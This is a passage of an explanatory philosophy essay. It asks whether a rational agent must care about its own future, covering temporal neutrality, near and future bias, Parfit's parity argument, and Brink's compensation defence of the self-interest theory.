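# Prudence, Morality and Rationality: Must a Rational Agent Care About Its Own Future?

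## What prudence, rationality and discounting mean in this dispute

In philosophy, prudence means giving one's own future welfare its due weight when deciding now. Most people regard someone who lacks prudence as irrational, but regard someone who lacks concern for others as a bad person who isn't necessarily irrational. Philosophers have long asked whether one can defend both opinions together. Their question overlaps with one that economists face whenever they discount future benefits, counting them for less than present ones. Both topics go back to Plato. In the *Republic*, his character Thrasymachus dismisses justice as silly good nature, as Philippa Foot recalls in *Rationality and Goodness*. According to Ahmed's *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018), Plato also thought that people who favour nearer goods make something like the mistake of taking distant things to be small.

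A man of thirty spends everything he earns, though he knows he will be poor and ill at seventy and expects nobody to rescue him. He doesn't care what happens to him then. He might be irrational, or doing something wrong, or both, or neither. The same four verdicts are possible for a woman who hears her neighbour in pain through the wall and could easily help, but doesn't care. Nobody will ever find out, so concern for her reputation gives her no selfish reason to help.

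In *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), Foot described a case similar to the first one to her interviewer, Alex Voorhoeve. A young smoker says that he doesn't care about the chance of lung cancer in twenty years' time. Foot then added that he does care about being well dressed at 40, just not about his health at 40. Voorhoeve granted that the smoker was consistent but still wanted to say that he was failing to recognise something he should recognise. When Foot asked where that "should" came from, Voorhoeve suggested "normalcy", withdrew the suggestion, and admitted to being conflicted. He had reason to be, because if the smoker reasons correctly from what he cares about, the fault must lie in what he cares about, as it would for the woman who ignores her neighbour.

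### Prudence, justice and charity

The word "due" in the definition of prudence deliberately leaves open how much concern each part of one's life should get. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, notes that philosophers usually take prudence to require equal concern for all parts. If the definition included that requirement, anyone who gave age seventy slightly less weight than today would be imprudent by definition, and a large part of the dispute would be settled without argument. Leaving "due" open allows a person to hold that total indifference to one's old age is irrational but a mild discount is not.

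Justice means giving others what they are owed. Foot's examples are keeping contracts and respecting other people's lives and property. Lying, cheating and bearing false witness are unjust. Charity means caring about the good of others for its own sake, which covers much more than giving to the poor. The woman who ignores her neighbour lacks charity, and she would lack justice too if she stole the neighbour's savings.

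"Morality" here means justice and charity together. Hobbes claimed that these two contain all moral virtue. Gardner remarks in *The Virtue of Charity and its Foils* that some may find this list too short, since it has no separate place for honesty, loyalty or courage. The omission probably matters little here, because someone who doubts that he has reason to be just when it is against his interests will have the same doubt about being honest.

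### Two senses of "irrational"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes two failings that people call "irrational". One is incoherence among an agent's own beliefs, preferences and intentions. For example, someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so he must get on his bike now, but doesn't intend to get on his bike. We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing anything about his circumstances, because the conflict is among his own beliefs and intentions. The same conflict would exist if he were planning a murder instead of a shopping trip.

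The other failing is not responding correctly to reasons. A person who bets her life savings on a horse race may have perfectly coherent attitudes. People call the bet irrational because there are strong reasons against it, which one can see only by looking at her situation. Foot had this second sense in mind when she told Philosophy Experiments, in *The Natural*, that practical rationality is "taking the right things as reasons". Her two examples closely resemble the two cases above: that a child is hungry is a reason to feed it, and that smoking will kill you is a reason not to start.

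The spender meets the first standard, coherence at a single moment. He wants pleasure now, believes that poverty will follow, has no wish about how things go at seventy, and spends, and none of these attitudes conflicts with another. He would become incoherent if he also intended to own a house at seventy and believed that this required saving. But the woman next door is coherent too, so this standard gives no ground for calling him irrational and her merely wrong. Anyone who wants to keep that ordinary pair of verdicts has to find the difference elsewhere, perhaps in coherence over time. A plan has time consistency if the agent still prefers it later when only the date has changed, and the spender may well regret his plan at seventy. Philosophers disagree about whether a conflict between a man's preferences at thirty and his preferences at seventy counts as incoherence.

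By the second standard, whether the spender and the woman are irrational depends on which reasons exist. If the spender's misery at seventy is a reason for him now, whatever he wants, then he is ignoring a reason, and so is the woman if her neighbour's pain is a reason for her in the same way.

Some philosophers won't use the word "rational" for the second standard. They grant that there are reasons and that people ought to follow them, but they hold that a person's rationality depends only on what is in her mind. In their stock example, which the encyclopedia gives, Lois eats a piece of fish that contains salmonella, and she has no way of knowing. She had a decisive reason not to eat it, yet she wasn't irrational. Defenders of the second sense answer that rationality requires a response only to the reasons that a person's evidence makes available. Brink similarly distinguishes objective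 reasons, which the facts supply whether or not the agent knows them, from subjective reasons, which depend on what the agent believes or could reasonably believe. He treats prudence as a theory of objective reasons in the first instance. The spender is described as clear-headed, with evidence that matches the facts, so that he can't be excused on grounds of ignorance.

In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2024) declines to choose between the two senses and uses "irrational" to mean only that a person is making some kind of mistake. This is sensible for a survey, but readers then have to check which kind of mistake each argument concerns, because we learn little about whether someone cares about the right things from a proof that his preferences conflict.

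### Temporal neutrality

The standard account of prudence comes from the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who was looking for principles that are self-evident without being empty. He thought "one ought to aim at one's own good" risked being empty, since "good" may just mean what one ought to aim at. Adding "on the whole" gives the principle content, because a person's good on the whole has parts that fall at different times in a life, which raises the question of how to weigh them against each other. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) answered "that Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now."

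This is temporal neutrality, the principle that when a benefit or harm occurs does not in itself affect how much it matters. In everyday life it mostly means not preferring a smaller present good to a greater future one. It doesn't depend on Sidgwick's view that pleasure is the only good, since someone who thinks that knowledge or friendship makes a life go well can be just as neutral about when they come. Brink adds that neutrality should also cover trades between different kinds of good, such as the spender's choice between parties and health. He quotes Frank Ramsey, who called bias between times "ethically indefensible", and John Rawls, who counted neutrality as part of being rational.

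Sidgwick set two principles about persons beside his principle of prudence. His principle of justice is that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, the mere fact that they are different individuals can't make it right for A to treat B that way. The second principle, which leads to his principle of benevolence, is that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. These principles clearly resemble the principle of prudence, and Sidgwick saw that an egoist who asks why he should care about other people can also be asked why he should care about his own future.

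There are several ways to depart from neutrality. Near bias is caring more about one's nearer future than one's further future because it is nearer. The spender is an extreme case of this. Future bias is caring more about future pains and pleasures than about past ones. Podgorski describes a film lover who shows both biases: he buys tickets for the first night although the seats would be better a week later, and he leaves the cinema a little sad that the film is over. Podgorski also describes a man who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, purely because he hates pain on Mondays, a preference hardly anyone would defend.

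### What neutrality allows

A time-neutral person can have many reasons to want things sooner. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* gives the example of Annie, who wants to eat her liver cake now rather than later. She may think that she might never get to eat it if she waits, or that she will be full by evening. She is time-neutral if her preference would vanish once those factors were removed, and near-biased if she still wants the cake now with those factors held fixed.

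Uncertainty is the most familiar of these factors. Distant events are harder to predict, and a person is less likely to be alive to enjoy a later benefit. Even a neutral planner should multiply a benefit by its probability. Age can also matter. Sidgwick allowed that a week ten years from now may be more important than a week now because one's means or capacity for happiness has grown, and Brink makes the same point about the "prime of life", when a given amount of money may buy more happiness. He compares this to a parent with two children, one of whom has a serious disability. Equal concern for both may mean spending more on one of them.

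Ahmed sets out two further grounds for discounting that apply to money. A hundred dollars today can earn interest. Also, each extra dollar matters less to a person than the last, so someone who expects to be richer next year will get less out of a hundred dollars then. Neither ground gives the spender a reason to spend now. Interest is a reason to want to *receive* money early, but once he has it, interest is a reason to save it. And he expects to be poor at seventy, so a dollar would do him more good then than now.

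The shape of a life is a harder case. Some people think a life that goes from failure to success is better than one with the same events in the opposite order. Brink doesn't endorse this view but thinks it is compatible with neutrality, because on this view the order of events adds to the value of the whole life. Podgorski compares it to wanting to have children after getting married, which is a preference about sequence. One way to tell such a preference from near bias, which shifts with the present, is that it stays the same as time passes.

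Pure time preference is giving future welfare less weight merely because it is later, after allowing for uncertainty and every other difference. Ahmed isolates it by supposing that a person is certain to receive the later good and certain that it will be worth just as much to him when it comes. The reasons for discounting money then no longer apply, because nobody can earn interest on a unit of well-being and each unit is by definition worth as much as the last.

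Weakening psychological connectedness is a possible ground for discounting that does not fit comfortably under either heading. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at two times. It usually weakens over the years, and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person may rationally care less about his later self as it does. Such a person would be discounting for the weaker links, not for the passage of time itself.

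### The discounted sum

Economists and decision theorists write a preference between times as a weighted total. Let w(t) be a person's welfare t years from now, and let D(t), the discount function, be the present weight of one unit of welfare at that delay. Then

total value = D(0) × w(0) + D(1) × w(1) + D(2) × w(2) + …

or, for short, the sum of D(t) × w(t) over all t. For a neutral person D(t) is 1 at every delay. The most common alternative is

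D(t) = 1/(1+r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate. This is exponential discounting, in which each year's delay multiplies the weight by the same discount factor, 1/(1+r); hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, takes off proportionally more for a year's delay soon than for a year's delay far off.

A thirty-year-old who discounts future welfare at 3% a year multiplies its weight by about 0.971 for each year of delay. Over forty years this compounds to 1/1.03^40, so welfare at seventy gets about 31% of the weight of welfare today.

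Suppose that a spree would add 10 units to a thirty-year-old man's welfare now and reduce it by 25 units when he is seventy. A neutral planner would refuse it because the man would lose 15 units overall. If future welfare is discounted at 3% a year, the later loss counts for only about 7.7 units and the spree looks worthwhile, as it does at any rate above roughly 2.3%. Uncertainty about whether he will live to seventy wouldn't by itself make the spree worthwhile in this example. If he had an 80% chance of living that long, the expected loss would be 20 units, still twice the gain.

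The same arithmetic applies to money, which causes much confusion. A hundred dollars at 3% interest grows to about $326 in forty years, so a dollar due then is worth about 31 cents now. A temporally neutral person accepts this and objects only to giving welfare forty years from now 31% of the weight of welfare now.

The spender's D(40) is zero. No finite discount rate in the formula makes the weight zero, though a rate of about 12% a year reduces it to 1%. A theory could therefore count the spender's attitude as a mistake without counting a 3% discount rate as one.

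### The possible answers

On the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do what is best for himself over his whole life, so the spender is irrational and the woman who ignores her neighbour need not be. A defender of that verdict may appeal to agent-relative reasons, which hold for one particular person, and say that the spender has a special reason to prevent his later pain because it will be his. The present-aim theory is a family of theories on which reasons depend on what the agent wants or values when acting. On its simplest version, neither the spender nor the woman is irrational. According to the parity argument, a theory of reasons must treat differences between persons and differences between times alike, so either both are irrational or neither is. Foot holds that both are defective in practical rationality, because justice and charity belong to it as much as prudence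 does. Others hold that the spender does wrong, much as he would if he left someone else to be poor and ill at seventy. Those who follow Parfit on connectedness may think that some discounting is rational, at least for a man who at seventy will have little in common with his present self.

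## The argument that prudence and concern for others stand or fall together

Egoists often ask utilitarians why anyone should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of somebody else. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick thought that egoists had a similar question to answer: "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" He saw no philosophical ground for exempting them from it. He raised the question in a chapter on the proof of utilitarianism, after noticing that people expect a proof that they should aim at everyone's happiness but not a proof that they should aim at their own.

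The question is hardest for followers of Hume, who held that the permanent "I" is a fiction and that a person is only a series of connected feelings. On this view, the spender's feelings at thirty and at seventy belong to one series, but it isn't clear why that should make his later feelings matter more to him now than his neighbour's do.

Sidgwick did not want to reject prudence, which he had already called self-evident. He soon dropped the question because common sense doesn't demand reasons for pursuing one's own interest. He also admitted that utilitarians can't refute an egoist who claims only that his own happiness is his ultimate end. Nobody can prove that the difference between his happiness and other people's isn't all-important for him. A man who lives for the moment could presumably say the same about the difference between his present and future happiness.

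### Persons and times

A theory of reasons must specify whose good gives an agent reasons, and at what times. The simplest answers to these two questions give four possible theories.

| | Only present good counts | Good at any time counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the agent's own good counts** | Presentism | Self-interest theory |
| **Anyone's good counts equally** | (no usual name) | Neutralism |

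The names "presentism" and "neutralism" come from *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, where Brink calls the self-interest theory a hybrid and the other two its "purebred" rivals. Neutralism is neutral about both persons and times, and utilitarianism is its best-known form. Presentism is relative about both. The self-interest theory is relative about persons and neutral about times, so a benefit counts only if the agent gets it, but it doesn't matter when. The remaining combination, neutral about persons and relative about times, is also a hybrid but plays no part in the dispute.

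The present-aim theory belongs with presentism. The grid simplifies the theory, though, because a person's present aims may include his children's happiness or a comfortable old age.

The parity argument claims that the hybrid is unstable. Its steps are these:

1. On the self-interest theory, whose pain it is affects what an agent has reason to do, and when the pain comes does not.
2. Both are differences of position. Moving a pain from one person to another, or from one date to another, leaves it just as painful for whoever feels it.
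3. Anyone who gives weight to one of these differences and none to the other needs a ground for treating them differently.
4. The obvious ground for ignoring dates, that a later pain hurts just as much, is also a ground for ignoring whose pain it is. The obvious ground for caring whose pain it is, that the other man's pain isn't mine, has a counterpart in the thought that next year's pain isn't happening now.
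5. So, unless somebody finds a better ground, reasons are either neutral about both persons and times or relative about both.
6. If they are neutral, reason requires concern for other people as well as prudence. If they are relative, it requires neither.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued for the second half of step 4. In a passage that Brink quotes, he wrote that if a reason can have force only for the agent, "it can have force for ..."

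Step 6 supports charity more easily than justice. Someone who gives everyone's welfare equal weight needs no special reason to help a neighbor, but he might break a contract with her whenever that did slightly more good elsewhere. A neutral theory doesn't have to take this form. Brink mentions the possibility of dividing benefits fairly among the stages of a life, as egalitarians want to divide them among people. But the parity argument doesn't establish which principle of distribution to adopt, so a defender of justice would have to argue for one separately.

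### Proximus and the two-edged reply

Parfit (1983), in *Rationality and Time*, tested the self-interest theory on an imaginary man called Proximus, who is strongly near-biased. Proximus often chooses a much worse pain later over a mild pain soon, even though he knows the facts and thinks clearly. He doesn't regret his bias, whereas Hume called this tendency a "natural infirmity" that Hume himself might very much regret. Parfit imagined Proximus without regret to make the comparison with the self-interested man fair, because philosophers don't usually imagine that man regretting his bias in his own favour.

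Suppose Proximus prefers ten hours of pain next year to one hour later today. He must be giving next year's pain less than a tenth of the weight of today's. A self-interested man who would let a stranger suffer for ten hours to spare himself one gives the stranger's pain less than a tenth of the weight of his own. He needn't treat everyone this way, since, as Parfit points out, a self-interested man may love certain people, and then their suffering makes things worse for him. The self-interest theorist has to say that Proximus is irrational and the self-interested man is not.

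The self-interest theorist will first object that Proximus knowingly chooses what is worse for himself, and that nothing could be more irrational. Proximus can agree that when two pains differ only in how bad they are, one should reject the worse. But his two pains also differ in when they occur, and he now cares more about the worse pain being later than about it being worse. The self-interest theorist therefore has to show that distance in time shouldn't count.

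The natural objection to near bias is that a pain will hurt just as much when it comes, however far off it is now. Parfit considers this by far the best objection, but he thinks a self-interest theorist can't use it, because "a pain is no less painful because it is someone else's." If the objection shows that Proximus is irrational, it also shows that the man who leaves the stranger to suffer is irrational.

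A self-interest theorist may object that my pain next year will hurt *me*, while the stranger's pain won't. Parfit replies that this objection confuses two claims. The first is that delay doesn't make a pain less painful, which is true but applies equally to the stranger's pain. The second is that delay doesn't make a pain any less mine. This is also true, but it only means that a difference in time is not a difference between persons. Proximus never denied that, and he asks why a difference between persons should matter if a difference in time doesn't.

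Calling Proximus's preference arbitrary doesn't help the case against it. Podgorski explains that in this debate, a difference between two things is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one of them, so a critic who calls the date of a pain arbitrary is assuming what they need to show. The critic also can't rely on the fact that the date isn't part of the pain's intrinsic quality. Whose pain it is isn't part of its intrinsic quality either, yet hardly anyone thinks it irrational for a parent to care more about a pain because it is their child's.

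Some writers say instead that Proximus lacks "prudential rationality", a kind of rationality concerned with one's own interests. This is easy to establish but may not matter much. Podgorski remarks that one could just as well define "Monday-prudential rationality" for people with a special concern for Mondays. These writers would still have to show that Proximus is irrational all things considered, and in particular that a man who cares about his overall good cannot rationally also care about when things happen to him.

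### Pain yesterday or pain today

The self-interest theorist might stop looking for an argument and say it is obvious on reflection that it matters who suffers but not when. Parfit tests the claim that timing doesn't matter with a case about past pain.

A man wakes up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. Surgeons can't use anaesthetic because the patient has to cooperate. Afterwards they give patients a drug that makes them forget the last few hours, so the man can't remember whether he has had his operation. The nurse knows that either he suffered for ten hours yesterday or he will suffer for one hour later today. While she goes to check, he very much hopes that he suffered for ten hours yesterday.

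The drug makes the comparison fair. A person can only believe that a future pain will come and, to some extent, imagine it, and the drug puts the man in the same position toward his past pain. Parfit also gives a version without amnesia, in which the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and is finished, or he suffered for two hours and faces another hour today. Parfit would again prefer the first, though it means five hours of pain in total instead of three.

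He thinks most people would share these preferences and wouldn't call them irrational. If they are right, the timing of a pain sometimes matters, and the self-interest theorist can't condemn Proximus on the ground that it never does. Podgorski finds the intuition even stronger. A patient who shrugged on hearing that her operation was still to come would seem bizarre to him, which suggests that common sense requires future bias rather than merely permitting it.

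The bias can also hide near bias. Parfit imagines a patient who could have a treatment now or wait a year for new equipment that would make it half as painful. If he also discounts pain by half over a year, the later treatment bothers him only a quarter as much. He may still choose the earlier one, because waiting would mean a year of dread.

### Whether causation explains the difference

Parfit rejects the obvious defence that there is no point in worrying about the past because nobody can change it, whereas the further future is still open. He describes a prisoner who knows that he will be tortured later today and can do nothing about it. The prisoner dreads the torture and will be greatly relieved when it is past. Since his dread doesn't depend on being able to do anything, lack of control can't be what makes indifference to the past reasonable.

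Perhaps this is too demanding, since attitudes are general and can't fit every case. People who worried about past pains would have less attention to spare for future ones, which they usually can affect. But as Parfit points out, near bias can be defended in a similar way. We have less time to prevent a pain that is coming soon, so attending to it is usually more urgent.

The self-interest theorist has one more difference to appeal to. Proximus can act on his bias by putting off a pain and making it worse, while nobody can move a pain into yesterday. So near bias does harm and future bias seems harmless. Parfit has three replies:

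- An attitude can be bad for someone without being irrational. Grief makes people unhappy, and that may be a reason to try to get over it in time, but it doesn't show that they have no reason to grieve.
- "Bad for us" here means bad over a whole life, counting every part equally. Proximus rejects that standard, so the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove.
- Future bias is bad for us too.

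The last reply depends on another imaginary man, Timeless, who is as distressed by a month of agony ten years ago as by one ten years ahead, and takes as much pleasure in looking back as in looking forward. Parfit thinks Timeless would be better off than we are. He can safely dwell on only the good parts of the past, whereas ignoring possible future troubles is dangerous. He would also mind ageing and death much less, because he would have more to look back on as he had less to look forward to. Parfit acknowledges that these gains may be smaller for people who mostly enjoy making plans. But even if future bias were good for us, his first two replies would still hold.

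### Whether time's passage explains it

Timeless would be no happier to learn that he had a ten-hour operation yesterday than that he will have it later today. Most people feel that he is making a mistake, but it is hard to say what it is. Telling him that the pain is "over and done with" only repeats that it is in the past.

One might appeal to the passage of time to justify future bias. Future pains come closer until someone is suffering them, and past pains only recede. But philosophers disagree about whether time really passes. On what Podgorski calls the static view, events are ordered as earlier and later, and "past" and "future" only indicate where they lie in relation to a speaker, much as "left" and "right" do. If that is correct, future bias starts to look like caring more about what happens on one's left. On the dynamic view, events really are past, present or future, and they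 change from future to present to past.

The dynamic view is compatible with a justification for future bias but doesn't provide one. Podgorski considers its main versions. If only the present is real, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past is real and the future isn't yet, one ought if anything to prefer pleasures in the past. Future bias would fit best with the theory that the future is real and the past no longer is, which almost nobody accepts. Podgorski also raises a difficulty with a time-travel example, in which a patient can have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel back to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. The longer operation would be in the world's past, but she would not have experienced it yet, and choosing it seems foolish. So people apparently care about what comes later in their own experience, whatever its date.

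Parfit has a different objection, based on pain in other people's lives. An exile hears that his dying mother will suffer terribly for several months. The next day he learns that the message had the dates wrong, and that she has already suffered for those months and died. If past suffering can't matter, he should be greatly relieved, but Parfit is sure that in the exile's place he would be almost as distressed as before. Yet Parfit says he is completely indifferent to his own past pain, including three dreadful days in 1979. The passage of time can't explain the difference, because the mother's pain is also past.

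He concludes that the self-interest theorist has two defensible positions, both hard to believe. One is that timing never matters, which would make relief at the end of one's own suffering irrational. The other is that past suffering can't matter because time passes, which would make the exile's grief irrational.

Someone who takes the first position must also explain why people mind an agony most while they are in it. Parfit suggests that this is not irrational in itself, since agony is bad only because of how much one minds it at the time. It would be irrational to act on this attitude by ending the agony now if that meant a worse one later.

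### Whether future bias is a mistake after all

Brink takes the first position and tries to weaken the intuition behind the operation case. He says the preference is unstable because a patient asked before entering hospital, or after leaving it, would choose the one-hour operation. It also doesn't extend to other bad things. Someone who can't remember last night's office party would rather disgrace himself slightly this evening than discover that he disgraced himself badly last night. The preference largely disappears when the pain is somebody else's. Evolution could well have produced it whether or not it is rational, because worrying about future pain helps an animal survive.

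The instability is weaker evidence than Brink suggests. Anyone who thinks it matters whether a pain is over will expect his preference to change once it is. The other points do show that future bias is narrow, but even a narrow bias is a counterexample to the claim that timing never matters. Brink adds that the comparison is unfair because people dread a future pain but feel nothing about a forgotten one. But a few hours of dread would have to be about as bad as nine hours of surgery to explain the preference, and in Parfit's second version the patient does remember being in pain.

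Parfit based his statements about what most people would feel on his own reactions and those of people he knew. Podgorski says that psychologists have studied future bias much less than near bias, and gives Caruso and colleagues (2008) as a rare example. He also cites Greene and colleagues (2022) for doubts about whether the bias is confined to pleasures and pains. If it is not, that would count against Brink's point about disgrace. But he notes that the experiments examine people's time-biased attitudes and their causes, not whether people consider those attitudes rational. So even if a large majority preferred to have had the ten hours of pain yesterday, that would not answer Parfit's main question.

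Other philosophers have looked for actions in which future bias does harm. Tom Dougherty's case (2011) requires a patient who is also averse to risk, so she will accept a small loss to narrow the gap between a good outcome and a bad one. In Podgorski's version, Dolores has an even chance of a two-hour operation on Monday, which she will forget, or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. Before Monday, she takes a nasty-tasting pill that shortens the longer operation by ten minutes and lengthens the shorter one by ten. On Tuesday, still not knowing which operation is hers, she can take a second nasty pill. It takes ten minutes off a Wednesday operation, but if she has already had hers, it will cause ten minutes of pain on Wednesday as bad as the operation's.

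| Minutes of pain | If the operation is on Monday | If it is on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 120 | 60 |
| First pill only | 110 | 70 |
| Both pills | 120 (110 Monday, 10 Wednesday) | 60 |

If Dolores doesn't care about past pain, on Tuesday she faces either no pain or 70 minutes of it. The second pill narrows that range to 10 or 60 minutes, so she takes it. She ends up with exactly as much pain as if she had refused both pills, and has also had to put up with two bad tastes. A temporally neutral Dolores would have refused the second pill, because it would widen the gap between her possible totals, from 110 and 70 minutes to 120 and 60.

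This argument improves on the complaint that future bias is bad for us over a whole life. Dolores would have been better off without the pills by the standards she held before Monday and by those she held on Tuesday, so we can see that something has gone wrong without assuming neutrality. The fault itself is less clear. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan (2015) blame the risk aversion. They argue that twice as much pain is twice as bad, and that someone who gives something up to avoid an even gamble between no pain and double pain is treating the double pain as more than twice as bad. Podgorski replies that Dolores may value the pains correctly and simply dislike the gamble. He doubts the argument for a different reason, which is that people whose values change for ordinary reasons can lose out in the same way. Someone who cares about his career when young and about his family later may make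 sacrifices for choices that he later makes further sacrifices to undo, and few would call him irrational for having changed.

Christian Tarsney's (2017) argument does not rely on risk aversion. In Podgorski's retelling, a demon who has given Tim thousands of electric shocks offers him one more. The demon will send a message back in time so that the earlier shocks numbered 10,000 if Tim accepts and 10,005 if he refuses. A future-biased Tim refuses. Podgorski adds an earlier offer, on the first day, to cancel three shocks soon in exchange for two after the final choice. Tim would accept this offer and suffer 10,004 shocks in total, when he could have had 10,001. Philosophers who think time travel is impossible may not be persuaded. Tarsney also gives a version without time travel, but it works only on a disputed decision theory, on which an act can be worth doing for what it indicates about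 the past.

Greene and Sullivan's own argument is based on regret. Jack wins a free dinner that he can take on any night of the coming week, and every night is equally convenient. If he is future-biased and dines early, he will spend the rest of the week wishing that the dinner were still to come. He can avoid this regret only by dining on the last night, although the food is no better then. But Jack may not have to care about such regrets. A film lover who foresees leaving the cinema a little sad, for example, may reasonably ignore that sadness when he buys his ticket.

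Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, had already argued that anyone who rejects either near bias or future bias should reject both, because both lead to bad planning and the same psychological error probably explains them. He thinks of practical rationality as whatever reliably brings about the things people value, given their beliefs. On that conception, Parfit can't so easily separate whether an attitude is bad for us from whether it is irrational, and his example of grief is much less persuasive. Many philosophers would reject the conception for that reason.

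A person's relation to himself at other times might also seem to justify future bias. Dale Dorsey defends near bias by appealing to partiality, the extra concern that goes with close bonds. But Podgorski observes that partiality would, if anything, favour the past over the future, since a person knows his past self better and may owe him some gratitude. Karhu (2022) points out that a person's future experiences depend on his present states of mind, while his past ones don't. It is hard to see why this difference should justify greater concern. A teacher's beliefs shape those of his students, but nobody infers that he should care more about their welfare than about that of his own teachers.

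The self-interest theorist has something to explain whether or not future bias is rational. If it is rational, he has to explain why near bias isn't. If it is irrational, he can say that the timing of suffering never matters, but he still has to explain why it matters who suffers.

### The replies open to the self-interest theorist and his critics

Given the parity argument, those who think that reason requires prudence but not morality need to explain why it treats the two differently. The argument doesn't refute them, and Parfit allows that there may be arguments showing that who feels a pain matters in a way that its timing doesn't. Philosophers have replied in four main ways.

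1. *Explain the difference between persons and times.* Brink does this by appealing to compensation: the person who makes a sacrifice for his own future will himself get the benefit, and someone who makes one for a stranger may get nothing. This denies step 4 and keeps the ordinary verdicts on the spender and the woman next door.
2. *Be neutral about both.* Thomas Nagel argued that a person's future interests give him reasons now, and that other people's interests do so in a similar way. Both the spender and the woman then ignore reasons that they have.
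3. *Be relative about both.* Parfit developed this reply into the present-aim theory. The spender needn't be irrational, though one could still hold that he treats his later self wrongly.
4. *Reject the choice between neutral and relative reasons.* Foot, who counted all three virtues as parts of practical rationality, didn't have to derive one from another or treat persons as if they were dates. She could call a child's hunger a reason to feed it without first deciding how much next year's toothache should count.

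## The view that reason requires prudence but not morality

Sidgwick put the parity question to egoists, but he also thought they could answer it. He wrote that common sense treats the difference between one individual and another as "real and fundamental", so a person has a concern with the quality of his own life that he doesn't have with the quality of anyone else's. For this reason, Sidgwick thought nobody could refute the egoist.

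According to Brink in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Sidgwick thought the parity question was unanswerable only for people who accept Hume's scepticism about the self. If the man who spends his money at thirty is the same person who is poor at seventy, that identity links him to his later poverty, whereas a woman has no such link to her neighbour's pain.

The spender can agree with all of this and add that the distinction between now and later is real and fundamental too. Anyone who holds that reason requires prudence but not morality has to explain why one distinction matters to what a person should do and the other doesn't.

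### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick didn't hold that view, because he thought universal benevolence was as self-evident as prudence. These two rational principles could conflict. Suppose the woman would lose something by helping her neighbour and never get it back, but the neighbour would gain more. An egoist would advise her to stay in bed, while someone who took up what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe would advise her to get up. Sidgwick found no third principle to decide between the two, and he called this a dualism of practical reason.

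The conflict would disappear if doing one's duty were always in one's own interest in the end, for instance because a just God rewarded it. Sidgwick wanted this to be true but, as Bloomfield recounts in *Eudaimonia and Practical Rationality*, found no intuition in himself that it was. Without that assumption, Sidgwick thought, we have to admit a fundamental contradiction in our apparent intuitions about reasonable conduct, and it would seem necessary to "abandon the idea of rationalising" morality completely.

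Bloomfield compares this to being told that the most rational thing to do is both to take your umbrella and not to take it. He wonders why Sidgwick, on reaching a contradiction at the end of a long book, didn't suspect that his method was at fault. He also complains that the result leaves defenders of morality with no answer to a determined egoist.

The umbrella comparison is fair if each principle is a strict requirement. But Bloomfield also describes Sidgwick as thinking it no less reasonable to take self-love as one's ruling principle than to take conscience, which sounds more like two permitted options. If a rational person may follow either principle, then the spender is irrational and the woman who stays in bed is only wrong, as we ordinarily judge. She follows self-love, and a woman who got up would follow conscience. The spender follows neither, because his spree takes away more welfare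 at seventy than it gives him now, which makes it worse for him over his whole life and worse for the world.

This may be the neatest way to conclude that reason requires prudence but not morality, although Sidgwick saw a contradiction and didn't take it. Its weakness is that it must justify admitting exactly two principles. The spender would like a third, which allows a person to favour the present, and Sidgwick's only reply to him was that common sense doesn't demand a defence of prudence.

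### The compensation argument

A better answer to the spender comes from a debate about utilitarianism. Rawls objected that utilitarians take the way one person sensibly trades off the parts of his own life and apply it to a whole society, as if everyone in it were a single person. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons," and philosophers call this the separateness of persons objection. Rawls accepted such trade-offs within a single life, and *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* points out that he agreed with Sidgwick on this.

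People often accept some pain for a greater benefit later, as when they go to the dentist. Nozick argued that it doesn't follow that some people should bear burdens so that others can benefit more, because there is no "social entity" that bears the burden and then enjoys the benefit. There are only different individuals, and the one who bears the burden gets no "overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

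Brink uses this thought to defend the hybrid structure of the self-interest theory. A person is compensated for a sacrifice only if they also benefit from it. This happens automatically within a single life, but between two lives it happens only if the beneficiary gives something back.

Suppose a man can give up 5 units of welfare now to produce 8 units later, either for himself or for a stranger, and the 8 units are certain.

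| Who gets the 8 units | His loss now | His gain later | His net result | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He does | 5 | 8 | +3 | +3 |
| A stranger does | 5 | 0 | −5 | +3 |

A utilitarian looks at the last column and sees no difference between the two sacrifices. Brink points to the column before it, where the man comes out ahead if he makes the sacrifice for himself. It is therefore rational for him to make it, whatever the date of the benefit. If he makes it for the stranger, he loses 5 units. This would explain why the self-interest theory is neutral between times but biased towards the agent.

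The stranger might repay him. If she later gave back 6 of her 8 units, he would end up 1 unit ahead and she would end up 2 ahead. A lot of ordinary cooperation works like this, and an egoist has good reason to take part in it. But the woman next door can expect nothing from her neighbour, and nobody will find out what she did.

The argument improves on the replies to Proximus, Parfit's near-biased man, because it identifies a feature that sacrifices within a life have and uncompensated sacrifices for others lack. The self-interest theorist no longer has to rely on the fact that a later pain hurts just as much, which is equally true of a stranger's pain.

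### Does the present self get anything back?

The obvious objection is that the man's present self loses 5 units and won't be around to enjoy the 8 that his later self gains. His present self seems to be in much the same position as the man who helps the stranger. If it is wrong to balance one person's loss against another's gain because persons are separate, it might also be wrong to balance a loss in one period of a life against a gain in another, because those periods are separate too.

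Brink replies, first, that even a successful objection wouldn't help someone who favours the present. People who reject utilitarianism because persons are separate usually still want equal concern for everyone, but interpret it differently. They may want an equal distribution, or follow maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. If periods of a life were like separate people, each period would have a claim to equal concern. Brink calls this temporal impartiality. Temporal neutrality is only one version of it, in which a gain at one time can outweigh a smaller loss at another.

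The difference matters in practice. Here are two lives in which a man could give up 5 units now for 8 later.

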